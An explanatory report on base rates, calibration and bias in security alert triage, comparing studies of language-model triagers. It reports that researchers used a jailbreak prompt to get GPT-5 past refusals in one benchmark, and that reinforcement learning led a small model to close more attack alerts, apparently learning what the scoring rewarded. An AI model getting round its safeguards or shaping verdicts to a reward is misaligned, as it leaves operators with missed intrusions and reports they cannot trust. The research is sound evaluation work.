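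The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) recently moved its fraud standard away from trust without adopting presumptive doubt. The revised standard applies to audits of periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026. IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in the Fraud and Going Concern Standards* (2025) lists two deletions. The first is a sentence that let auditors accept documents as genuine unless they had reason to think otherwise. The second is a reference to the auditor's past experience of the managers' honesty, which was removed so that auditors would approach each audit with a "fresh pair of eyes".

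Accounting firms objected that dropping the sentence on documents might seem to widen their duties, according to IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2025). Regulators wanted to go further and delete the same principle from the board's general standard, where it remains for now. The board refused to require a "suspicious mindset" because it didn't want to blur the difference between ordinary and forensic audits. By contrast, an earlier British review by Sir Donald Brydon recommended adding "professional suspicion" to the existing idea of scepticism, according to IAS Plus' *Sir Donald Brydon issues his report* (2019).

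From a Bayesian point of view, ignoring a client's ten honest years seems to discard evidence, but that record is flawed because it counts any fraud the auditor missed as honesty. A security team's record of benign alerts has the same flaw. The neutral stance is a rule about what evidence to collect. It doesn't require giving fraud a probability of 50%, so an auditor can follow it while believing that most managers are honest. The revised standard includes a reminder that managers are often best placed to commit fraud, so the auditor may need to check their answers against other sources.

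### Calibration within each alert class

A triager is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model gives 10,000 alerts intrusion probabilities that add up to 10, and 10 turn out to be intrusions, it is calibrated overall, but it can still be badly wrong about particular classes of alerts.

Suppose that half of the 10,000 alerts come from a remote-administration rule and contain eight intrusions, and the other half come from a malware rule and contain two. The true rates are 0.16% and 0.04%. A model that swaps these rates still predicts ten intrusions in total. If it closes every alert with a predicted probability of intrusion below 0.05%, it would dismiss all the remote-administration alerts and miss eight of the ten intrusions.

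If the model were biased towards benign explanations, there would be more intrusions than it predicts in the classes where intruders can pass for administrators, perhaps offset by fewer than it predicts in other classes. If its leaning were accurate, the predictions would match the outcomes in each class, including those where the predicted probability of intrusion is close to zero.

This test needs a lot of data and a check on the dismissed alerts. If a model gives each of the 8,992 explained alerts a 0.011% probability of being an intrusion, it predicts about one intrusion among them. Finding three would not be strong evidence of bias, because three or more would occur about 8% of the time even if the model were accurate. Finding nine would be very strong evidence. One quarter of data can therefore reveal a large bias, but not a twofold or threefold one.

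### Changing the base rate

An evaluator can also give the triager the same alerts in two settings with different base rates, along with past cases from which it can learn each rate. Raising the base rate from 0.1% to 1% multiplies the prior odds of intrusion by about ten, so the posterior odds for every alert should rise by the same factor. For an alert with a benign explanation, the probability of intrusion should rise from 0.011% to 0.11%. That is above the 0.05% threshold, so an accurate triager would stop dismissing these alerts.

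A triager with a fixed habit of believing benign explanations would keep dismissing the alerts, or would raise its probabilities by much less than a factor of ten. Levine and Street disagree on a similar point. Levine holds that people believe by default until something triggers suspicion, while Street holds that their leaning depends on context. The evaluator should compare probabilities as well as verdicts, because an accurate triager may have no reason to change its verdict on an alert far from the threshold.

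Sensitivity (d′) should stay the same when only the base rate changes. If d′ falls as intrusions become rarer, the triager is probably examining alerts less carefully, which is a fault even if its average leaning still looks right.

### Removing the explanation

A more direct test is to take an alert with an unverified benign explanation, remove the explanation, and compare the verdicts. Whether an unbiased triager should change its verdict depends on how many intruders use the same explanation. In the original example, the odds of intrusion are 1 to 8,991 for explained alerts and 9 to 999 for unexplained alerts, so removing the explanation should multiply the odds by 81. If 9 of the 10 intrusions came with the explanation, removing it should leave the odds unchanged.

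An accurate triager would be strongly reassured by a benign explanation in a network where intruders rarely copy it, and hardly at all in one where they routinely do. A biased triager would be equally reassured in both. Evaluators can sharpen the test by adding a version in which a record the intruder could not have written, such as the approval system's own log, confirms the explanation. A triager that weighs evidence well should find this version more reassuring than the unconfirmed one. If it finds both equally reassuring, it is responding to how the explanation sounds.

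Changes in wording are simpler to interpret. A triager may be more likely to dismiss an alert when the same unverified claim is written at greater length or with more confidence. If the new version contains nothing that an intruder would find harder to write, the triager is biased, whatever the base rate.

### Planting known attacks

Evaluators can plant attacks among ordinary alerts to count misses without relying on a team's own records. They can use recall on the planted attacks to test for bias if they also know how many benign alerts the triager escalates. Recall alone is not enough, because a triager with the best possible criterion may still miss many of the attacks.

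Suppose two triagers each catch 65% of planted attacks. The first escalates 1.5% of benign alerts, which gives a d′ of 2.56 and a c of about 0.9. The second escalates 27%, which gives a d′ of 1.0 and a c of 0.11. The first tells attacks and benign alerts apart well and leans strongly towards dismissal. Its threshold for escalating is exactly right for the owner of the test server, for whom a miss costs $5,000, but much too strict where a miss costs $100,000. The second has almost no leaning but tells them apart less well. It needs better evidence or judgment, because changing its threshold would mostly trade misses for false alarms.

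The mix of cases matters too. In many tests about half of the cases are attacks, and a triager that learns this will sensibly become more suspicious than it would be on a real network. The planted attacks should be as rare as the evaluators can afford, and some should carry cover stories. A test on 50 attacks that finds a recall of 90% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so a test with few attacks may not distinguish good recall from mediocre recall. (Planting cases to keep reviewers alert is a separate practice, with its own mixed evidence.)

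*HESP* (2026), a study of triage agents, defines the missed-attack rate as the share of cases needing action in which the agent's verdict named a benign cause. Its false-escalation rate measures the reverse error. It calculates both rates only from investigations that reached a verdict, and counts unfinished ones in a separate unresolved rate. Otherwise, an agent that gave up on every difficult attack could appear to miss very few.

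### Checking the reasons behind correct verdicts

HESP also records how often an agent names the wrong cause, which can happen even when it correctly escalates or dismisses an alert. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) examined this in people. Twelve full-time analysts at one operations centre in the German-speaking countries were given six cases from the centre's own alerts. They had 30 minutes, with their usual tools but no AI, to decide whether each case was a real security problem and write down why. Three reviewers then judged the explanations.

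| Case | True status | Correct verdicts, of 12 | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled scan by the company's own scanner | Benign | 12 | 8 |
| Developer traffic that a firewall rule allows | Benign | 11 | 1 |
| Contact with an attacker's control server | Hostile | 9 | 5 |
| Windows connectivity checks | Benign | 9 | 2 |
| Repeated traffic from a Wi-Fi device | Benign | 9 | 3 |
| Malicious PowerShell script | Hostile | 10 | 4 |

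The analysts were right in 60 of 72 decisions (83%). Moosmann and colleagues count 22 of those 60 (37%) as having a correct explanation. Their abstract gives 39% because it leaves out three correct verdicts that came with no explanation. Their case-by-case figures add up to 23 rather than 22, which doesn't affect the result. A larger doubt is that in a footnote they call the alert about Windows connectivity checks a true alarm, although they scored it as benign. If the footnote is right, the share of correct verdicts falls to 75%.

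The developer traffic is the best example of the problem. Eleven analysts correctly dismissed it, but only one could explain why it was harmless. Some participants confirmed that they had relied on a feeling that the activity was normal. An intruder using a developer's machine might have given them the same feeling.

But this doesn't prove the analysts were biased. A sense of what is normal can be a base rate learned from experience, and the reviewers did not accept "everything is normal" as an explanation. Moosmann and colleagues also acknowledge that analysts may have known the reason and expressed it badly. Most participants said they had too little time. The study covered 12 people from one centre, so the percentages may be quite different elsewhere.

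A stronger test is to change the fact the triager says it relied on. Several analysts explained the scan by looking up the source address in the company's list of machines and finding that it belonged to the company's scanner. If the same traffic came from an address not listed as a scanner, a triager who relied on that fact should become more suspicious. A triager who would still dismiss the alert had another reason. If that reason is only that scans are usually harmless, the triager's confidence should match the measured rate of harmless scans from unknown machines.

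Language models can fail in the same way. Tsegai and colleagues found that investigations which retrieved no records ended in 937 correct dismissals and 211 missed attacks. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), all ten models noticed a telephone-fraud attack, but only two recognised the account holder as its victim. An empty search is a good reason to dismiss an alert only if the search would probably have found something had there been an intruder. If the records were missing or the query was wrong, the empty result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence for dismissal, even in the 937 cases where dismissal was correct.

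## How language models lean when their triage is measured

The dismissals after empty searches come from an experiment with GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. Tsegai and colleagues gave the model one alert at a time, with tools for searching the surrounding records. The model chose what to search for, then decided whether to escalate or dismiss the alert. It triaged the same 1,247 alerts with each of five methods.

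### Five ways of investigating the same alerts

| Method | How the model works | Attack alerts dismissed, of 225 | Benign alerts escalated, of 1,022 | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict | 91 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.4 |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen after reading the last result | 116 | 15 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations and a majority vote | 122 | 3 | 2.6 | 1.4 |
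| Self-Refine | An investigation, then a critique and revision of its own verdict | 115 | 65 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Chain-of-Verification | An investigation, then checking questions that it writes and answers itself | 158 | 69 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

(Some of these counts follow from recall and F1 scores that Tsegai and colleagues report, and the last two columns follow from the counts.)

Direct-Prompt did best but still dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The criterion c is above zero in every row, which indicates a leaning towards dismissal. In the example of 10,000 alerts, if a miss costs $100,000, the best criterion for each of the five methods would be somewhat below zero.

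GPT-4.1 may have assumed a base rate that would be reasonable elsewhere but was too low for this sample. Under the bell-curve model, Direct-Prompt's cutoff corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 120. In this sample, where 18% of alerts came from the attack, that amounts to escalating only when an attack is about 96% probable. But the model saw one alert at a time, and at a base rate of 0.1% the same cutoff would suit a network where a miss is about eight times as bad as a false alarm. The likelihood ratio rests on a single false alarm, and a second would have halved it. Tsegai and colleagues scored verdicts, not probabilities, so their results can't show whether the model misjudged the chance of an attack or required too much evidence before escalating.

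Reviewing its own work made the model worse at telling attacks from benign alerts. With Self-Refine, it caught 116 attack alerts and raised 8 false alarms before its critique, and caught 110 and raised 65 afterwards. If the model had only become more willing to escalate, it would have caught more attacks too. In 74 of the 95 reversals, the model had seen no new record, so it was reinterpreting what it had already read. With Chain-of-Verification, the checking questions cut the number of attack alerts caught from 121 to 67 and added 53 false alarms. The criterion hardly moved, but d′ fell from about 2.2 to 1.0.

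The records usually contained enough information to recognise the attack. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were escalated by at least one method, and only three had a log line identical to a benign one, apart from the time and process number.

### Empty searches

Verdicts on attack alerts depended heavily on whether a search found anything. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of these alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%.

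Finding nothing in an investigation was almost no evidence that the alert was benign. Across the five methods, 211 of 1,125 investigations of attack alerts (18.8%) found nothing and ended in dismissal, as did 937 of 5,110 investigations of benign alerts (18.3%). The ratio of these rates is 1.02. The counts leave out the few empty investigations that ended in escalation, and allowing for them puts the likelihood ratio between about 0.9 and 1.3. Among the alerts that the model dismissed after finding nothing, 18.4% were attacks, compared with 18.0% of the whole sample.

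Empty searches may have falsely reassured the model, or the model may have applied a strict criterion, dismissing alerts by default unless it found strong evidence of an attack. The results fit both explanations. To separate them, Tsegai and colleagues would have needed the model's verdict before each search as well as after it. Either way, the immediate cause of these misses was missing evidence. On the 120 attack alerts where both ReAct and Direct-Prompt found records, ReAct escalated 79 and Direct-Prompt 85. ReAct did worse overall because its searches came back empty more often.

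Four of the five methods also made fewer successful searches before dismissing an alert than before escalating one. Chain-of-Verification, for example, averaged 1.68 before a dismissal and 2.55 before an escalation. Dismissals should rest on more evidence than escalations, since only an escalated alert gets a second look.

The experiment has little bearing on whether models believe cover stories, because nearly all of its attack alerts come from web scanning, in which an intruder sends a server many requests to find weak points. Nobody would mistake this for an administrator's work. The two web-server rules behind these alerts fired only on the attack, so a triager who knew their history could have escalated every alert from them and caught 98% of the attack alerts with no false alarms. GPT-4.1 mostly missed an obvious scan, which is a different failure from believing an innocent explanation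 for suspicious administrative activity.

### Verdicts before and after an investigation

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026), in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*, measured how four models judge an alert with almost no information. They invented an alert that said only "Suspicious behaviour" and paired it with 30 minutes of web server logs from either an attack or a harmless period. In the bare version, the model received the alert and a summary of the network monitor's records, such as the number of events and the most active addresses, and had to answer malicious, benign or uncertain.

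In the other version, the model investigated each case through separate calls. One call chose searches from a short menu, another summarised the results, and another gave the verdict or sent the case back for one more round. Eilertsen and colleagues ran every combination 100 times. Each cell below gives the number of malicious, benign and uncertain verdicts, in that order.

| Model | Attack, bare | Attack, investigated | Harmless, bare | Harmless, investigated |
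|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0 / 1 / 99 | 94 / 0 / 6 | 0 / 14 / 86 | 1 / 89 / 10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0 / 100 / 0 | 81 / 4 / 15 | 0 / 100 / 0 | 0 / 52 / 48 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 / 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 0 / 0 / 100 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0 / 35 / 65 | 95 / 3 / 2 | 0 / 63 / 37 | 1 / 85 / 14 |

Without the investigation, no model classified the attack as malicious in any of 400 runs. Eilertsen and colleagues write that the models wrongly classified it as benign, but their table shows 264 uncertain verdicts and 136 benign ones. The difference matters because an alert with an uncertain verdict would normally go to an analyst. Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5-mini responded sensibly to the lack of evidence by returning uncertain verdicts.

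Gemma 3, a small open model from Google, accounts for 100 of the 136 benign verdicts. It also called the harmless period benign every time, and Eilertsen and colleagues report that it still did so when they varied the input. A verdict that never changes has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives no evidence about whether an attack occurred. This is the clearest case of bias in these experiments, yet the model would have scored almost perfectly on a real network's alerts because nearly all of them are benign.

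With the investigation, no model called more than 4% of the attack runs benign, so better evidence removed nearly all of the misses. GPT-5-mini called the attack malicious in all 100 runs and the harmless period uncertain in all 100. Its answers separated the two periods perfectly, but it would never have closed an alert. Sending every uncertain case to an analyst would therefore save no work, while treating "uncertain" as "benign" would have classified every run here correctly.

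All 100 runs for each model concern the same attack, so the percentages measure how consistently the model judges that attack and give little indication of how it would judge others. The attack was also conspicuous, with 286 failed logins to one account, and the instructions for the investigating step listed repeated login failures among the things to look for.

### Models that suspect too much

Other tests have found the opposite leaning. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) introduces SIABench, a benchmark that includes 135 network alerts. For each alert, the model gets a recording of the traffic and tools for examining it, and must decide whether the alert is a true or a false positive.

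| Model | Attack alerts caught, of 55 | Benign alerts cleared, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 54 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, called 34 of the 80 benign alerts attacks. Jajodia and colleagues see this as a bias towards treating alerts as genuine threats. Its criterion of −0.43 does lean towards escalation, but its main weakness is its low d′ of 1.25. For a triager with that d′, the best criterion at the base rate and costs of the 10,000-alert example would be about −0.56, so GPT-4o-mini was about as suspicious as it should have been for that network's owner. The owner would have saved money with a triager that was better at telling attacks from benign alerts, but would have lost money by making GPT-4o-mini less suspicious.

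GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025, did much better and differed slightly in which way they leaned. GPT-5 raised no false alarms and missed three attack alerts, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised seven false alarms and missed one attack alert. The difference in misses is too small to mean much. Zero false alarms among 80 benign alerts is also compatible with a true rate of almost 4%, or about 370 false alarms among 9,990 benign alerts. GPT-5 at first refused some of the tasks as policy violations, so Jajodia and colleagues used a jailbreak prompt, which is written to get around a model's restrictions. The model might behave differently in normal use. The attacks were again of kinds that are not disguised as administration, including password guessing, floods of traffic and botnet activity.

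In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) found much more suspicion among the five models they tested. Their benchmark, AuditBench, uses system logs, which list what each program on a computer read, wrote, started and connected to. They split the logs into chunks and asked the models whether each chunk showed an attack. One set of logs came from a public dataset, and they recorded another in their own laboratory. They gave the models the laboratory logs in two forms: the raw logs, and a condensed version that lists each action as a link between a program and the thing it acted on.

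| Model | Benign chunks flagged, public data, of 145 | Laboratory data, condensed, of 21 | Laboratory data, raw, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 115 | 18 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 116 | 18 | 7 |

On the public data, both Gemini 2.5 models flagged about 80% of the benign chunks. All five models caught all five attacks, but a model gets credit for an attack if it flags any chunk of it, and the attacks were three to seven chunks long. A model that flagged 80% of chunks at random would catch all five about 99% of the time, so the Gemini 2.5 results are consistent with almost no ability to tell attacks from ordinary activity. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini flagged 8% of benign chunks, which is better evidence that they can tell the two apart.

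In the laboratory data, one model's leaning changed with the form of the log. The two right-hand columns describe the same five benign recordings, but Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 86% of the chunks in condensed form and 6% in raw form. The activity, its base rate and the harm from a missed attack were the same in both. Condensing a log removes detail, though, and some of that detail may have made the activity look innocent, so the gap is not clear evidence of a bias caused by presentation. Gemini's suspicion may instead be a response to missing evidence, as GPT-4.1's dismissals were. Chunk sizes also differed, at 400 condensed lines and 1,000 raw ones. Anand and colleagues also read the explanations for the false alarms and found that models reacted strongly to unusual names and large volumes of activity, both of which backups and software installations produce.

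Whether a language model leans toward dismissing alerts or escalating them seems to depend as much on the model as on the procedure around it. When Tsegai and colleagues ran several open models through AIDA on 300 alerts, Gemma 4 31B caught all 54 attack alerts and raised 31 false alarms, while GPT-OSS 120B missed 21 attack alerts and raised 5 false alarms.

### Gemini models in a simulated company

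Canale's simulation is closer to the dispute over benign explanations because its harmless activity was designed to resemble attacks. It covers two days at a company with 200 employees. Detection software combined weak signals into 114 alerts, and Gemini 3.1 flash-lite and Gemini 4 then decided which ones to close. Canale counted attacks by case, where a case is one simulated attack and all its log entries. The detection software had caught 39 of 73 cases before either model reviewed the alerts.

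| Triage | False positives a day | Attack alerts closed, of 59 | Detected attack cases lost, of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 31 | 17 (44%) |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 21 | 12 (31%) |

Both models removed about 90% of the false positives, but that figure is misleading on its own because it leaves out the attacks they missed. Over the day and a half that Canale scored, Gemini 4 spared the analysts about 44 false alarms and missed 12 attacks. That trade is worthwhile only if a missed attack is less than about 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm. For flash-lite, the limit is about 2.6 times.

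The same error rates would look better on a network with fewer attacks. Among the 10,000 alerts, a triager with Gemini 4's rates would escalate about 1,020 benign alerts and miss between three and four intrusions, at a cost of about $407,000. This is less than the $499,500 for escalating everything, because there are many more false alarms to remove. It is still far more than the $149,950 that the simple rule of dismissing explained alerts and escalating the rest would cost if intruders didn't adapt.

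Made-up evidence and chance played little part in the misses Canale recorded, since neither model cited an event that wasn't in the evidence and a repeated run gave the same verdict on all 169 alerts. Missing evidence explains some of the misses. When Canale withheld information about people's roles, working hours and on-call status, flash-lite's recall fell from 0.30 to 0.21 with no change in false positives. Letting flash-lite search for its own evidence raised recall to 0.47 but also raised false positives from 2.7 to 18.7 a day, so much of that gain came from escalating more readily.

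The models' stated confidence was unreliable. Canale measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where 0 is perfect. Gemini 4 scored 0.18. Flash-lite scored 0.25, the same as answering 50% every time.

The instructions may have encouraged the models to close alerts. Canale's prompt says that legitimate activity that looks suspicious "is common" and gives examples, including routine engineering sessions, nightly backups and travel. This rough base rate would be true of nearly any real network, but 57% of the scored alerts in the simulation came from attacks. A model that followed the prompt would have required stronger evidence to escalate than the sample called for, so some attacks may have been missed because of the instructions. Every call used the same wording, so the experiment can't show how much this sentence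 mattered. Running the same alerts again with a stated rate of 57%, and then of 1%, would show whether Gemini adjusts its decisions to the stated rate, and whether it does so by the right amount.

### Training that rewarded closing alerts

Canale also trained a small open model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, to triage the simulated company's alerts. Before training, it closed 99% of the benign alerts and 84% of the attack alerts, which is close to Gemma 3's result of calling everything harmless. Canale first used supervised training, in which the model learns from alerts labeled with the right answers, and then reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and a program scores them.

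The scores for each verdict were:

| Verdict | If the alert is an attack | If it is benign |
|---|---|---|
| Benign (closes the alert) | −1 | +1 |
| Needs review | +0.5 | 0 |
| Malicious | +1 | −0.5 |

If the probability of an attack is p, the expected score for closing the alert is (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. The expected score for sending it to review is 0.5p. Closing scores better when

1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4

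A model that maximised this score would close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack, because closing an attack instead of sending it for review loses 1.5 points and reviewing a benign alert instead of closing it loses 1. Under this scoring, a miss is only 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, compared with 2,000 times as bad in the example of 10,000 alerts.

Canale left ten attack types out of the training, then tested the model on 83 alerts from four of those types to see how the training affected its handling of unfamiliar attacks.

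| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed, of 170 | Unseen types closed, of 83 | Benign alerts closed, of 159 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| One pass, then reinforcement learning (four runs) | 14–34% | 57–86% | 94–99% |
| The same, with a fivefold penalty for closing an attack (two runs) | 14–18% | 43–70% | 96% |

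After reinforcement learning, the model closed more alerts, both malicious and benign. On the unseen types, it became slightly worse at telling the two apart (d′ fell from 1.6 to between 1.1 and 1.5) and much more reluctant to escalate (its criterion rose from 0.4 to between 0.9 and 1.6). A second supervised pass raised d′ to 2.3 and brought the criterion close to zero.

The obvious explanation, which Canale calls a hypothesis, is that the model learned what the scoring rewarded and applied it most freely to attacks it didn't recognise. The trained model stated a confidence of 0.9 in every answer, so its answers didn't reveal its real estimate of p. The fivefold penalty should have lowered the break-even probability from 40% to about 15%, but the share of unseen attacks that the model closed fell from 57% to 43% in one run and rose from 68% to 70% in the other.

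Part of the reason is the training method, which compares each answer with seven others to the same alert and rescales the differences. If seven answers ask for review and one closes an attack, the closing answer gets the same rescaled score, −2.47, whether the penalty is 1 or 5. Also, only 18 to 39 of the 320 groups of answers in a given run affected the model, because in the rest all eight answers had the same score.

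Reinforcement learning can also reduce the share of attack alerts a model closes, which fell from 27% to 16% when Canale trained on all the attack types. The training may push a model towards a particular closing rate, whether the model starts above or below it. The model's criterion for closing alerts would then come from the training, and an operator could mistake it for the model's own judgement about how often intrusions happen.

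### Attacks that resemble administration

Most of the attacks in these experiments were noisy, so the results reflect the models' general leaning more than whether they believe innocent explanations. A few tests come closer to measuring whether they do.

Elastic tests more than two dozen models on a staged intrusion in which a legitimate-looking program called BluetoothService.exe loads a malicious file. One prompt describes the activity as "noise" and asks whether it is a real threat or a false positive. This is a good test of whether a model accepts benign explanations too easily, but the staged activity is always an attack, so a model that escalated everything would always reach the right verdict. To guard against lucky answers, Elastic gives at most 6 out of 10 to a model that reaches a verdict without looking up the evidence.

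Anand and colleagues tested whether models could find lateral movement, in which an intruder uses remote connections to get from one machine to another. Administrators routinely make the same kinds of connection. In the public data, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, found 7 of 19 instances, and GPT-5 found one. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed most of these actions even though it had flagged 79% of benign chunks as attacks. The scoring was demanding because models had to name the time of the connection and the target machine. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro found all five instances in the laboratory data, so the poor result may partly reflect how hard the public logs are to read.

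The most direct evidence comes from the alerts on unseen attack types in Canale's training experiment. Of these 83 alerts, 56 concerned an insider who used emergency access when there was no emergency. Companies give engineers this access so they can fix failures quickly, and the triage prompt lists its use during incidents as an example of common legitimate activity. The prompt therefore gave the model a benign explanation for this attack, which differed from the legitimate case only in that there was no incident.

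After one supervised pass, the model closed 25 of the 56 alerts. After reinforcement learning it closed between 41 and 55. After two supervised passes it closed only 10, with the same prompt and records, and without having seen this type of attack in training. The records for most of these alerts therefore contained the evidence needed to reject the innocent explanation, so missing records don't explain the first model's 25 misses. The twice-trained model also closed just as many benign alerts, so it wasn't simply stricter overall. The less-trained model accepted innocent explanations that the records contradicted.

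## Priors and closing rules proposed for model triage

An operator who uses a language model for triage can accept whatever leaning its training gave it, or can decide explicitly what probability of intrusion the model should start from and what must be true before it may close an alert.

Accepting a model's own leaning towards benign or malicious verdicts is risky. Khanna, Nandan and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity Detection Classification with Reasoning-enabled Language Models*, tested general-purpose models on 1,000 Windows alerts labelled by human analysts at a large operations centre. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised 97% of the benign alerts but called 53% of the malicious ones benign. That leaning might be reasonable where nearly every alert is harmless, but the reported error rates imply that about 61% of these alerts were malicious.

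### Five priors on the same 10,000 alerts

The table applies five proposals to the earlier example, in which the closing threshold is 0.05%. In every row, a benign explanation divides the odds of intrusion by nine and its absence multiplies them by nine.

| Prior | Explained alert | Unexplained alert | Action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured rate, 0.1% | 0.011% | 0.89% | Dismiss explained alerts | $149,950 |
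| Even, 50% | 10% | 90% | Escalate everything | $499,500 |
| Presumed hostility, 90% | 50% | 98.8% | Escalate everything | $499,500 |
| Worst case, 0.01% to 1% | 0.001% to 0.11% | 0.09% to 8.3% | Escalate everything | $499,500 |
| Measured rate kept outside the model | 0.011% | 0.89% | Dismiss explained alerts | $149,950 |

The measured rate for the rule and the network is the only prior here that produces accurate probabilities. Khanna and colleagues found by accident that simple rules based on such statistics can classify most alerts correctly. They used a program to rewrite their model's instructions for maximum accuracy, and it produced rigid rules, such as calling an alert benign if its prevalence (how common the activity is) was 70 or more. These instructions reached about 87.5% accuracy on validation data, close to the 87.7% that the team's fully trained model later reached. Khanna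 and colleagues rejected the rules as brittle and unhelpful to analysts. An intruder could also easily exploit them by using common programs.

A measured rate is unreliable when the records behind it are wrong or out of date. In one of Khanna and colleagues' examples, the model dismisses an alert about code injection into PowerPoint, partly because two fields, "precision" and "threatpct", are both zero. These fields appear to summarise how often similar alerts were real threats. If so, any earlier attacks that analysts wrongly closed would make the zeros misleadingly reassuring.

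An even prior appeals to people who distrust every available base rate. With prior odds of 1 to 1, the posterior odds equal the likelihood ratio, so the result depends only on the evidence in the case. But the resulting probabilities are far too high, adding up to about 1,806 intrusions across the 10,000 alerts when there are 10.

Someone using an even prior could make the right decisions here by closing alerts with an estimated intrusion probability below 50% instead of 0.05%. Benign alerts outnumber intrusions by 999 to 1, and a miss costs 2,000 times as much as a false alarm. Ignoring both facts moves the cutoff only slightly because the two errors nearly cancel. For the power company that would lose $1 million per miss, the same shortcut would cost about $1,050,000, compared with $499,500 for escalating everything.

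Presuming hostility is easier to justify where intruders routinely copy innocent explanations. A copied ticket number has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so a triager who starts at a 90% probability of intrusion remains suspicious after reading it. But that triager would struggle to close any alert, because getting from 90% to below 0.05% takes evidence 18,000 times as probable under innocent activity as under intrusion. Even an alert with a benign explanation would need three clean investigations as accurate as AIDA's, with independent errors. The 90% prior also counts the harm from a missed intrusion twice, since the closing threshold already allows for it.

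A cautious operator might assume a range of rates and choose the policy with the lowest worst-case cost. If the rate could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, dismissing explained alerts could cost as much as $1,049,500, so escalating everything is safer. But if the rate is really 0.01%, escalating everything costs about $440,000 more than dismissing the explained alerts. This caution is unnecessary if the range is narrower, because dismissing explained alerts and escalating the rest is the cheapest policy for any rate between about 0.006% and 0.45%. The measured 0.1% could therefore be four times too low without changing a decision.

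Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, set out the assumptions behind this kind of caution. In their simplest model, the attacker chooses how often to attack so as to cause as many errors as possible, but can't change how an attack looks. They distinguish this attacker from one who only wants to avoid detection. Most intruders are probably closer to the second kind, so the worst case may overstate the danger from the frequency of attacks. It may also understate the danger from disguised attacks, because varying the base rate doesn't change the ratio of 1/9.

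The last proposal keeps the measured attack rate outside the model. The model outputs only the strength of the evidence, software combines this with the rate, and a written policy sets the threshold for closing alerts. For example, suppose a calibrated model was trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign alerts, and it gives an alert with a benign explanation a 10% probability of being an attack. Those are odds of 1 to 9, and the training odds were 1 to 1, so the likelihood ratio is 1/9. The software multiplies this by the network's attack odds of 1 to 999 and gets 1 to 8,991. This is below the threshold odds of 1 to 2,000, so the software closes the alert.

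An operator can correct each number separately. If the base rate rises tenfold, the team changes one figure, without retraining the model, and the software starts escalating alerts that have benign explanations. If the owner decides that a miss is more serious, only the threshold changes. But the model has to produce a reliable number that doesn't already account for the base rate. If the alert includes the rule's past record, the model will factor it into its answer, and the software will then count it again.

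### CrowdStrike's calibrator

Khanna and colleagues at the security company CrowdStrike found that written reasoning made the model's probabilities useless. Their 30-billion-parameter model writes out its reasoning and then a one-word label. The reasoning usually already contains the conclusion, so the model gives the label a probability close to 100% whether the conclusion is right or wrong.

Khanna and colleagues therefore trained another copy of the base model as a calibrator. It reads the alert, the reasoning and the label, then outputs "correct" or "incorrect", and the system uses the probability of "correct" as its confidence. They trained the calibrator on four sampled answers to each of 388,336 training alerts. They then used later alerts to choose a confidence cutoff at which 98% of the alerts closed as benign were benign. Their analysts had said they would be comfortable with automatic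 closure at that level.

On test alerts from a week after that, the system closed 64.8% of the benign alerts at this cutoff, compared with 21.8% for a model trained to output only a label. The share of malicious alerts that the system could confidently put at the front of the queue rose from 34.7% to 53.0%. An untrained copy of the model could not serve as a calibrator because its confidence always stayed near 0.73, which left no high-confidence alerts to close.

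The new system closed more alerts on the test data than the label-only model, but a smaller share of them were benign (90.8%, compared with 98.3%), which the headline figures don't show. These figures imply that the new system closed about seven additional benign alerts for every additional malicious one. On that mix of alerts, the extra closures are worthwhile only if missing a malicious alert is less than about seven times as bad as a false alarm.

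The same system looks much better on a network with fewer attacks. If the whole test set was 61% malicious, like the 1,000-alert sample, the system closed about 4% of malicious alerts. With the same error rates on the 10,000 alerts, it would miss 0.4 intrusions on average and cost about $218,000, compared with $393,000 for the label-only model. Whether a system meets a rule that 98% of closed alerts must be benign depends on both the quality of the evidence and the base rate, so the rule can be too lax on one network and needlessly strict on another.

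Khanna and colleagues attribute the fall from 98.0% to 90.8% to differences between the two periods, and recommend monitoring and regular recalibration. The label-only model's figure fell only 0.6 points, so the better system was also less stable across the two periods. Anyone who had relied on the 98% figure would have closed more than four times as many malicious alerts as expected.

### AIDA's burden of proof

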